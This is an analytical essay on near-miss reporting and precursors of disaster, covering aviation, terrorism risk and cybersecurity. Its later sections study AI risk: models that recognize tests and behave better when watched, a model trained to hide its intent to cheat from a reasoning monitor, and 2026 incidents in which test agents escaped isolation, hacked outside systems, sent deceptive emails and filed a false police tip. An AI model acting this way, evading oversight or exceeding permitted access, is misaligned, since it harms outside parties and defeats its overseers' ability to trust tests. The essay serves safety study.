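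- **Measure safety with something other than the number of reports.** Reviews of hospital records show how much reporting can miss, and Edmondson's study shows how candor can make a better unit look worse.

Others rest mainly on the judgment of people who run such programs:

- **Protect people who report honest mistakes.** Reporting collapsed when the FAA withdrew immunity from its near-collision program around 1970, but Britain's pilots report without any immunity. Protection matters, though it is unclear how much a program must offer.
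- **Separate the receiver from whoever can punish.** NASA succeeded where the FAA had failed, but the pilots' associations gave their support at the same time. The VA did well with an internal system.
- **Collect no more reports than experts can read.** The English experience makes this plausible. No study has compared a small, selective system with a large one in similar hospitals.
- **Tell people what happened to their report.** Barach and Small recommended this, and workers often give a lack of response as a reason for not reporting.
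- **Make someone with authority answer each serious proposal.** Washington and Texas City show what can happen otherwise. Both are cases that investigators examined because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often a required answer would have changed the decision.

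## Why reports teach less as accidents become rare

René Amalberti, a French physician and psychologist, argued in 2001 that near-miss reporting loses much of its value once an industry becomes very safe. He was writing about ultra-safe systems, such as scheduled airlines and European railways, where accidents are too rare to judge the present risk from the accident record.

In a less safe industry, many accidents have a plain cause, such as an engine that keeps failing, and engineers can learn what to fix from reports of the same failure on other days. Once they have fixed these causes, the remaining accidents tend to come from several events that coincide, none of them a serious breakdown or error. Nisula (2018), who summarizes this argument in a dissertation on transport risk, notes that such combinations are difficult to detect with traditional safety analysis.

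Suppose an airline records 200 kinds of minor deviation. They can combine in 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. The safety staff may understand each kind and still not know which three would bring down an aircraft if they occurred together. Another thousand reports of each kind would not help much.

Amalberti also thinks that adding rules can make a very safe system more fragile. *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management* (Amalberti, 2013) explains that as procedures cover more of the work, operators and managers rarely face difficult situations and lose the habit of making hard decisions, which leaves them badly prepared for an emergency that no procedure covers. Rules can also move a risk elsewhere. Restrictions on blood donors cut the risk of passing on HIV and hepatitis tenfold but left fewer donors to give blood in an emergency.

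Amalberti's most contentious claim is that beyond a certain point, having fewer incidents may raise the risk of an accident. He drew on studies of human error in which people made one to three errors an hour, whatever their expertise, and detected 75% to 85% of them. Noticing their own slips helped them stay aware of the situation. He therefore advised very safe industries to tolerate a small number of incidents and monitor them.

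Some figures seem to support him, but they are weak evidence that incidents protect anyone, because a low incident count may only reflect reluctance to report. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, in which a lower incident rate went with a higher death rate (a correlation of −0.82). They also cite research finding that passengers are more likely to die on airlines that report fewer incidents.

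### Classes of risk and the "mythical frontier"

Amalberti's conference presentation *Patient Safety, Present and Future* classifies activities as very unsafe, unsafe, safe or ultra-safe. *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, 2005) gives approximate rates of catastrophe for many of the same activities.

| Catastrophes per exposure | Activities |
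|---|---|
| About 1 in 100, or worse | Climbing the highest Himalayan peaks; the most ambitious heart surgery on children |
| About 1 in 10,000 | Surgery in general; charter airlines; small chemical companies |
| About 1 in 100,000 | Large chemical companies |
| About 1 in a million, or better | Scheduled airlines; nuclear power; European railways; anesthesia for healthy patients |

An "exposure" may be a flight, an operation or a climb, so the table supports only a rough ranking, which is all Amalberti and colleagues claim. They explain the ranking by arguing that the safest industries gave up things the others still value. For example, airlines limit what a captain may attempt and train pilots to be interchangeable, while patients still choose a particular surgeon.

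In 2001 Amalberti doubted that existing systems could get past a "mythical frontier" of about one disaster in ten million operations. Nisula's summary also gives the figure as five in ten million. Airlines have not yet tested this limit. In *Safety tested by humans and organisations*, Amalberti (2023) gives an airline accident rate of seven per million departures in 1972 and one per million in 2017. These rates include many accidents that were not disasters. He describes safety figures as only now approaching one in ten million. Progress may well get harder near that level, but nobody has shown that it stops there.

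### What a clean record can prove

Even a record with no accidents is weak evidence that a very small risk is as small as people hope. If each flight has a probability *p* of an accident, the chance of *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", an analyst who has seen *n* flights without an accident can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

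To show that the accident rate is below one in ten million flights, an airline would need 30 million flights without an accident. Airlines worldwide make nearly 40 million flights a year, so together they could provide that evidence in about nine months. An airline with 500,000 flights a year would need 60 years, by which time it would have replaced its aircraft, its pilots and most of its procedures. A single accident during that period would raise the number of flights needed to about 47 million.

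Norway's railways have the same difficulty. Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, found only two major accidents there in 50 years, which killed 27 people in 1975 and 19 in 2000. Driving a car was about 35 times as dangerous as taking the train in data for 2002 to 2011, but only about five times as dangerous in data that went back to 1992 and so included the 2000 accident.

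Elvik and Voll learned more from the record by fitting a trend to all 50 years, which showed that accidents per train-kilometer had fallen by more than 80%. Their estimate of expected deaths from train accidents in 2011 still ranged from 0.33 to 1.01, depending on how many people they assumed a typical fatal accident would kill.

Testing a system before it enters service is limited by the same arithmetic. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined the requirement that critical systems on airliners suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

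Suppose an engineer has no prior knowledge of a program, and it runs for a time *t*₀ without failing. On Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours and a 90% chance of failing within the next 9,000. An engineer would have to test it without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds that it would run for another billion hours without failing.

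Engineers have some prior knowledge, but it rarely makes up for this much missing evidence. Even if a company's methods have produced ten highly reliable programs out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives the eleventh a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. A thousand hours of testing can justify a claim of a million hours between failures only for someone who more or less believed it before the test began.

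Littlewood and Strigini also explain why fixing faults improves reliability less and less. The faults that cause trouble most often tend to be found first, so the remaining ones are rarer and each repair gains less. During tests of one military-style command and control system, the running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. The most valuable discoveries in a near-miss program should likewise come early. Falling precursor counts at American reactors are therefore partly good news, but they also leave analysts with less to learn from.

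### Ten useful reports among 95,000

A safe industry can still collect many reports, because people can report ever smaller events. Norwegian railways received 2,722 incident reports in 2002 and 15,995 in 2011, when there were about 500 for every accident. Elvik and Voll could not determine whether hazards had increased or staff had become better at spotting and reporting them. They worried that staff might follow up reports less carefully once so few seemed to produce results.

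Suppose an aviation program receives 95,000 reports in a year, about as many as NASA receives, and ten of them describe parts of the next major accident. Suppose also that a filter catches 90% of the relevant reports and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the next accident | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not relevant | 4,750 | 90,240 | 94,990 |

Only about one flagged report in 530 is a true warning. One person spending an hour on each could read them all in two or three years. But the nine true warnings probably look much like the 4,750 false ones, and no airline or regulator could act on every report.

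A second filter of the same quality would cut the false warnings to about 240 and keep eight of the true ones, if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. If engineers built both filters from the same past accidents, the mistakes would probably not be independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in software, where programs that separate teams wrote for the same task tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

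The filter's 90% success rate is also optimistic. It is impossible to measure in advance, because nobody knows which ten reports matter until after the accident, as with the helicopter reports at Washington.

The calculation is too pessimistic about reporting in one respect, because it counts every report unrelated to the next disaster as a false warning. Some of the 4,750 would describe other hazards worth removing, such as a misprinted chart. Amalberti's argument is strong against trying to predict the next major accident from reports, but much weaker against using them to make cheap repairs.

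### How the Boeing 737 MAX reset the record

A new design can suddenly make an industry's past experience a poor guide. Airlines had flown Boeing's 737 for about 50 years when the 737 MAX was introduced in 2017. The new model had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing did not describe the software in the pilots' manuals.

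On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Bali for Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the copilot's. MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, then pushed the nose down repeatedly. With a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail, adjusted the stabilizer by hand and flew on to Jakarta.

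This was a near miss by the strictest definition, and the captain reported it twice. In the maintenance log, he noted the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the shaking column or the switches that had saved the flight. He also sent the airline an electronic safety report, where he did mention that the automatic trim had run in the wrong direction. He suspected the faulty speed reading was to blame.

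Mechanics in Jakarta worked on the faults in the log and released the aircraft after the systems passed their ground tests. They had no reason to suspect the sensor. On the aircraft's next flight, the following morning, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. That crew did not switch off the motor, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators listed the omissions from the log among the factors that contributed to the crash.

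The case supports only part of Amalberti's argument. One bad sensor was enough to start the sequence, so the accident did not come from a rare combination of harmless events, and a complete report of the first flight would have been extremely valuable. But the airline had less than a day to use it. The 737's long record also revealed nothing about this software, because earlier models did not have it. Even 300,000 flights by the new model without an accident would have ruled out only accident rates above one in 100,000 flights.

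Littlewood and Strigini had described this difficulty 25 years earlier. Engineers reasonably trust a new product more if it differs little from a proven one, but there is no accepted way to measure how much a difference in software matters, even between planes that look as similar to a passenger as the MAX and older 737s.

The lessons drawn from the first crash were also not enough to prevent a second. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a similar fault, and in December 2018 its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not corrected. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the correction. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people.

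### Recordings and machine reading

One reply to Amalberti is that safe industries should rely less on what people choose to report. The Lion Air jet's flight recorder had captured the shaking control column and the movements of the tail, which the crew left out of the maintenance log. The mechanics could have known about both if somebody had read the recording that night. Automatic data would solve the problem of incomplete reports, but somebody still has to look at the right measurement in time, and nobody did in Washington either.

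Computers can also read reports faster than people can. In April 2025 the FAA said it was using machine learning to search incident reports and other data for places where helicopters and airplanes came too close. It identified Las Vegas as one such place, and controllers there began giving pilots more warnings about nearby traffic. The agency said collision-avoidance alerts fell by 30% within three weeks.

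That is encouraging, although three weeks is a short time, the figure is the agency's own, and the FAA knew what to look for after the Washington collision. A harder test would give a program only the reports filed before a past accident, without telling it what happened, and check whether it ranked the relevant ones near the top. The program also must not have learned about the accident from later documents.

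### Studying normal work

The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel argues that organizations should study how work normally goes right, as well as what goes wrong. He calls the usual focus on failures Safety-I and the study of normal work Safety-II. Managers tend to know "work-as-imagined", the version in the procedures. Hollnagel wants them to learn about "work-as-done", including the shortcuts and adjustments people make to get through an ordinary day.

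This appeals to a very safe industry because every flight provides data and nobody has to wait for an incident. Airlines already do something similar in line operations safety audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on scheduled flights. These audits can reveal habits that pilots consider too normal to report, such as steep, fast landings like the ones that preceded the Burbank crash.

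Field research supports Hollnagel's description of work. Dekker and Pitzer cite a study of a planned shutdown at a nuclear plant, which found that the distinction between following the plan and improvising was too simple to describe how the staff kept control. But studies like this show how people work, not whether organizations that observe normal work have fewer accidents. According to Nisula, observation also has practical limits, because outsiders miss much of what experienced workers do and the workers' own accounts are often biased.

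In *Safety III*, the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2020) writes that Hollnagel's Safety-I does not match what she has seen in 40 years of safety engineering, except perhaps in a few of the least sophisticated organizations. She also accuses him of confusing workplace safety with the design of safe products and systems. The 737 MAX shows why the distinction matters. An engineer who studied the design could have found out before the first flight that MCAS depended on one sensor, but an observer in the cockpit could have watched hundreds of ordinary flights without learning this, because MCAS did not activate on them.

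Adaptability and safety can also conflict. Nisula describes research by Morel and colleagues on fishing skippers, who are extremely good at coping with the unexpected because they take serious risks all the time. Their skill alone does not make fishing safe. Stricter rules would probably save lives, but Morel and colleagues found that such rules almost always reduce people's ability to adapt. Amalberti knew of no industry that had kept both strict procedures and full expertise in handling exceptional events.

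### Simulation

Airlines try to preserve some of that expertise in simulators, where pilots can practice emergencies that most will never meet in the air. Engineers can also use a simulator to create a dangerous combination of events without waiting for it to occur. This is the most direct answer to Amalberti's point about harmless events that coincide, but it works only for combinations that somebody thinks to try.

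Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the tail when it should not. In September 2019 the NTSB reported that those tests had not included the sensor failure that could cause this, so the test pilots did not also face the shaking column and the conflicting speed and altitude readings. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it promptly. On the two flights that crashed, the crews had to work out what was happening while dealing with several alarms.

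## Harm from agents who plan and conceal

Precursor analysis assumes that barriers fail by chance. At the imaginary fuel depot, the float is no more likely to stick on a day when the valve is broken, and repairing the float does not make any other part more likely to fail.

This assumption fails for strategic agents, meaning people, groups or AI systems that choose their actions based on what defenders know and do. They can hide their preparations, so defenders see fewer precursors. They can also look for the weakest barrier and, once defenders have fixed it, change their method.

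### When an attacker changes targets

Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of success at target A and a 40% chance at target B, and has always chosen A. The defender then hardens A until the attacker's chance there is 10%. An analyst using a model built for accidents would assume that future attempts will fall on A as before, and would calculate that the risk has fallen by 80%. But the attacker moves to B, where he still has a 40% chance of success, so the risk has fallen by only 20%.

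Spending the same money to cut the attacker's chance of success to 30% at both targets would have been twice as good against him, because he could not do better than 30% anywhere. This option would score half as well under the accident model, because it cuts the risk at A by only 40%.

The defender would not learn about the risk to B from the record of past attempts, because nobody had attacked B and so it had no near misses. When attempts at A suddenly stopped, that would look like proof that the hardening had worked.

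The best-known evidence for this kind of substitution comes from airports, which began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) shows that hijackings dropped steeply over the next three years while other hostage-taking rose. The attackers mainly turned to kidnapping, which caused more casualties than hijacking in the 1970s. By the end of the decade, some hijackers had also found ways around the detectors.

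Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested the pattern on quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. They analyzed several kinds of attack together and estimated how each responded to a new policy. Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges. When the United States fortified its embassies, sieges became rarer but assassinations became more common.

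*For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, an account from Enders's university, the University of Alabama, describes the shift from hijacking to other attacks as one for one, which is probably too simple. Enders and Sandler also found that the detectors reduced incidents involving diplomats, so some kinds of attack decreased together. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which must have discouraged some hijackers at the same time as the detectors did. Clauset, Heger and colleagues (2010) argue in *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism* that rivalry between groups and public opinion also influence a group's tactics.

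Full substitution is therefore better treated as the worst case. If only half of the attackers in the example moved from A to B, the average chance of success across all attackers would be 25%. Hardening A would then cut the risk by 50%, compared with 20% under full substitution and 80% in the accident model.

### Estimating what an attacker will choose

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to apply probabilistic risk assessment to bioterrorism. Its first assessment, in 2006, ranked 28 biological agents. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, including the terrorists' choice of agent and target, and a computer combined these estimates much as the NRC's models combine the probabilities of pump and valve failures.

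DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. The committee concluded in 2008 that an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It said analysts should work out which attack would best serve the attacker's aims, given the defenses he can see, instead of asking experts how likely he is to choose each one. The committee advised DHS to correct this and other faults before basing decisions on the assessment.

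The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes several alternatives. In one model, the defender first chooses a set of defenses *d*. The attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack *a*. The defender then limits the damage with a response *m*, using only what *d* has already paid for. The defender should choose *d* to solve:

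min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *m* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigation(*d*, *a*, *m*)]

For targets A and B, this reasoning favors the plan that leaves the attacker a 30% chance of success at each. The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers. Red teams can find weaknesses that nobody had listed, but a government can't tell from the exercise which defense is worth buying.

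In a commentary titled *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) made the weaker argument that the DHS method would have led analysts to dismiss the 2001 attacks, because multiplying small probabilities for the target and the weapon gives a tiny result. But any single plot looks improbable in advance, and an analyst can still get a sensible total by adding up thousands of them. The fault is that the method treats an attacker's choices of target and weapon as chance events, when the attacker picks the combination that works.

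Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that a risk estimate can become wrong because attackers respond to it. An attacker who learns how the defender has ranked five possible attacks may avoid the top two because the defender is ready for them. Keeping the ranking secret does not remove the problem, because the attacker can do his own research.

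In their main example, attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can protect heavily against one, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. An attacker who knows only these odds will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. That saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for the split defense.

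Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. If it won't, he tries A. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the defense now saves 576,000. The better choice depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know.

The table uses the same numbers to show what happens to near misses before the defender adds any protection. It includes a case in which the attacker can investigate both options.

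| What the attacker can find out | Attack succeeds | Attack fails | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the odds | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Whether B will work | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Whether each will work | 72% | 0% | 28% |

Brown and Cox regard the last case as the safest for the defender, because the attacker sometimes gives up. But he succeeds just as often as in the second case and no longer makes the attacks that would fail, so a defender who waited for near misses would see none before the first disaster. Similarly, an attacker who waits until success is nearly certain will rarely fail in public.

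Records of past attacks can also point the wrong way. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender sees only the first row of this table:

| Attackers | Method A succeeded | Method B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Method B works about twice as often as method A for both skilled and less skilled attackers. Method A looks four times as dangerous only because the skilled attackers have mostly used it. If the defender blocks A and the attackers switch to B, their success rate will roughly double.

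DHS (2008) defended its approach before the committee's report came out. It said that its intelligence analysts already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they estimated the probabilities, and that one committee member had accepted this as reasonable. It also objected that the proposed models assume an attacker who knows which choices will do the most damage, which even the US government, after years of work on such models, could not always predict for a biological attack. A simpler analysis that DHS had run in parallel agreed with 75% to 80% of the rankings.

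The objection about all-knowing attackers is a good one. Planning for the worst case gives an upper limit on the possible damage, but it may lead to spending money on defenses against attacks that no real group could carry out. The agreement between the two analyses is less reassuring, because both could rest on the same mistaken assumptions about what terrorists would choose.

Barry Ezell, who had helped DHS survey expert opinion for its reply, later made a similar defense in a letter about Brown and Cox's article. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot account for information that only the terrorists have. Ezell also complained that toy examples do not show whether the alternatives would work at full scale. The examples prove that the DHS formula can give bad advice, but they do not show how often it does so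 in practice. Brown and Cox recommend spending less effort on guessing the target and more on helping power grids, water supplies and hospitals recover quickly from any attack.

### Failed plots and trial runs

Planned harm also has precursors. Plotters have to recruit people, visit targets and test equipment, and they often make mistakes.

In December 1994 Ramzi Yousef tested a small bomb on a Philippine Airlines flight, killing one passenger. A month later a fire in his Manila apartment led police to the Bojinka plot, a plan to blow up about a dozen American airliners over the Pacific. One of the plotters told interrogators that he had also discussed crashing an aircraft into CIA headquarters. Another, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, later proposed the September 11 attacks to al-Qaeda. Some of the hijackers in those attacks first took flights across the United States to observe the crews.

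These were precursors in the ordinary sense. Bojinka showed that the plotters wanted to destroy several airliners at once and had thought about using one as a weapon. That lesson was more useful than the most obvious one, to search harder for bombs, because the 2001 attackers did not need any. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that the CIA's counterterrorism center had not analyzed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon.

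Failed plots are common enough to study. Erik Dahl's *The Plots That Failed* (2011) examined 176 plots against American targets and found that informants and ordinary police work stopped far more of them than broad strategic warnings did. The sample probably contains too many careless plotters, because careful ones are less likely to get caught. The methods that stopped these plots may therefore work less well against the most dangerous groups.

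Computer security offers many more events. Attackers try the same methods on thousands of organizations, so companies can learn from one another's narrow escapes, as TWA could have learned from United's at Mount Weather. *That Was Close!* (Bair, Bellovin and colleagues, 2018) proposes a confidential reporting system modeled on NASA's. The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 defines a cybersecurity near miss and lets organizations report one voluntarily. An American law of the same year requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but it excludes events that threatened a system without compromising it.

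In a 2024 cybersecurity near miss, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a secret entry point in XZ Utils, a free program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the program's maintainer before adding the entry point. The altered program had reached mainly test versions of Linux when Freund found it, so his discovery probably prevented a very large number of break-ins.

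Freund published his findings at once, and engineers elsewhere began checking other programs for the same kind of takeover. But publication can also help attackers. A misprinted aviation chart stays the same after NASA describes it in a newsletter, while an attacker who reads how defenders found him can avoid the same mistake next time. A reporting program for cybersecurity therefore has to decide who sees a report and when, and it will sometimes be right to fix the weakness before explaining it.

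### Germanwings flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, the copilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died.

Several people each had some information that could have served as a warning. French investigators reported in 2016 that the copilot had suffered from severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and that from December 2014 he had consulted several doctors about new symptoms. Two weeks before the crash, one of them recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. None of the doctors told the airline or the aviation authority. German law protected medical confidentiality and was unclear about when a danger to the public justified breaking it.

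The copilot did not report his illness either, and he could have lost his license and his income if he had. Promises of confidentiality and limited immunity encourage people to describe honest mistakes, but they give no reason to report to someone who intends harm and needs to keep his job to carry it out. The copilot's colleagues could have reported him, but the investigators found no sign that those who flew with him had noticed anything worrying.

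The clearest precursor came that same morning, on the outbound flight. While the captain was out of the cockpit, the copilot briefly selected a dangerously low altitude several times. The aircraft was already descending on a controller's instructions, so its path did not change and nobody noticed. The flight recorder captured the settings, but airlines usually analyze such recordings days or weeks later, and an analyst would have had little reason to look for those settings.

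The earlier medical evidence was much less specific. Depression is common and hardly ever leads to such an act, so if a program treated every depressed pilot as a threat, almost all its alarms would be false. It would also give pilots another reason to avoid doctors. The investigators recommended support groups run by fellow pilots, better insurance for those who lose their licenses, and clearer rules for doctors. These measures could encourage a pilot who is ill and afraid for his career to seek help, probably long before he becomes determined to hurt anyone.

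Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the 2001 hijackings to keep attackers out, and the stronger door also kept the captain out. In November 2013, the captain of a Mozambican airliner had locked out his copilot and crashed the plane in Namibia, killing 33 people. The airline industry therefore had a warning that the stronger doors could protect the wrong person, but it came from a fatal accident rather than a near miss.

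### People who misuse AI

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can see many attempts at misuse, including failed ones. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims it had identified.

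Such reports are useful to other AI companies because the same people may be trying several models. But if one company closes fewer accounts, the drop is ambiguous in the same way as the fall in hijackings after 1973. The users may have given up, learned to hide their purpose, or moved to a model they can run on their own computers, where no company sees what they ask. Only a count across many providers could begin to distinguish these explanations, and it would still miss privately run models. The US government's October 2026 definition of a control incident excludes actions that an adversary directs, so this kind of misuse needs a separate reporting channel.

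### Models that recognize a test

An AI model could be a strategic agent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system with harmful aims would have good reason to behave well while people could still correct it. If it could predict what its developers would notice, it would act on those aims only when it expected to succeed. It would resemble Brown and Cox's attacker, who can investigate every option before acting, and its failures would be too rare to serve as warnings.

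Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real tasks, but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of tests. In 1,000 tests, its developers would see it misbehave once on average, with a 37% chance of seeing no misbehavior. By the rule of three, a clean result would suggest a rate below 0.3%, but the real rate is more than 30 times that limit. The rule fails because the tests are not a fair sample of how the model behaves in real tasks.

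The same arithmetic supports the main reply to Bostrom. If an earlier model recognizes only 70% of tests, its developers should see about 30 cases of misbehavior in 1,000. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argued in 2015 that a system with bad aims would probably reveal them through clumsy attempts at deception before it became good at it. Developers could then learn from these near misses, if abilities improve gradually and somebody studies the early cases.

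Developers can make those cases harder to detect by penalizing them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. A count of openly stated intentions to cheat would have fallen sharply, but as with the hardened target, much of the danger remained.

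Models in 2025 could recognize many tests. Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human comparison group scored 92%.

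Recognizing a test can also change what a model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes an attempt to train models not to deceive their users or secretly break rules. After training, OpenAI's o3 model did so in 0.4% of test cases, down from 13%. But the trained models also stated more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this belief made them behave better. An unknown share of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

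Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which commented on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated examiner. When researchers weakened the model's internal signals associated with tests, it misbehaved somewhat more often. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had seen a high level of test awareness in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Because of this, Apollo did not think its preliminary tests could provide much evidence about the model's aims.

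None of these results shows a model hiding a long-term plan. A model may behave differently in a test because it interprets the situation as a puzzle or fiction, and it may mention tests because its training data includes discussions of them. The results support Goertzel to the extent that researchers could detect the models' awareness of being tested and measure its effect. The AI agent incidents of 2026 were also detected, but no one can tell from the detected cases how many others went unnoticed.

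Test awareness can count as a precursor even without proof of bad intent. Testing is one of the barriers between a dangerous model and the public, and a model that recognizes tests weakens that barrier, just as a sticking float weakens an alarm. Developers can measure this weakness before anything goes wrong by recording how often a model recognizes a test and how much its behavior then changes. The measurement will become less reliable if later models recognize tests without mentioning it, so records from today's models, which mention it more often, are worth keeping.

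## Whether AI failures give recognizable warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An AI agent is a model that can act on its own, for example by running programs or filling in web forms. The break-in injured nobody, and most of the other agent incidents that companies have described since did little damage. These incidents may matter more as precursors of something much worse, such as agents that disable a hospital's computers or keep running after their developers try to stop them.

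An event has to pass four tests to be a useful precursor:

- It shares causes with the feared harm, as the high liquid levels in the Texas City tower did with the explosion.
- Somebody notices it early enough to act.
- Analysts can rank it by severity, so that it stands out from thousands of trivial events.
- Its lesson still applies when it arrives, even if the system has changed in the meantime.

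### How long the incidents went unnoticed

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. They got online anyway, used credentials that other people had leaked, and took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

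Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received an alert three days later, but it concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the attack on July 21.

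On July 23, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar. A week later, it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests, and that the first break-in was in April. In August, it found a fourth case that its first search had missed.

In late July, agents in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute targeted real people and organizations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that they created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog, describes an OpenAI agent that entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics while researching spending on medicines. Nobody has found that it saw personal information.

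The mildest cases became public in October. Anthropic's models had submitted 20 applications through the US State Department's visa website, and PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) gives the dates. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the police's chronology.

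In this table, a dash means that none of these accounts gives a date.

| Incident | Happened | Noticed by the tester | Those affected told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 19–20 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics website | June 18, 2026 | — | — | By late September |
| Anthropic: three break-ins | From April 2026 | After July 23 | Within days | July 30 |
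| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | — | September |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 25–28, 2026 | By August 4 | By August 4 | August 4 |
| Anthropic: visa forms | 19 in August 2025, one in May 2026 | Late September 2026 | October 8 | October 9 |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

The Institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. At OpenAI, the alert came eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the police tip, about seven months to find its January break-in, and 13 months to find the first visa forms.

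Anthropic found its cases by searching for them after another company's disaster, much as American reactor owners found old flood hazards after Fukushima. It first searched for serious break-ins and only later for milder events. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes the company as saying the milder cases "had minimal real-world impact". The visa applications were incomplete, so officials never processed them, and a spam filter caught the police tip.

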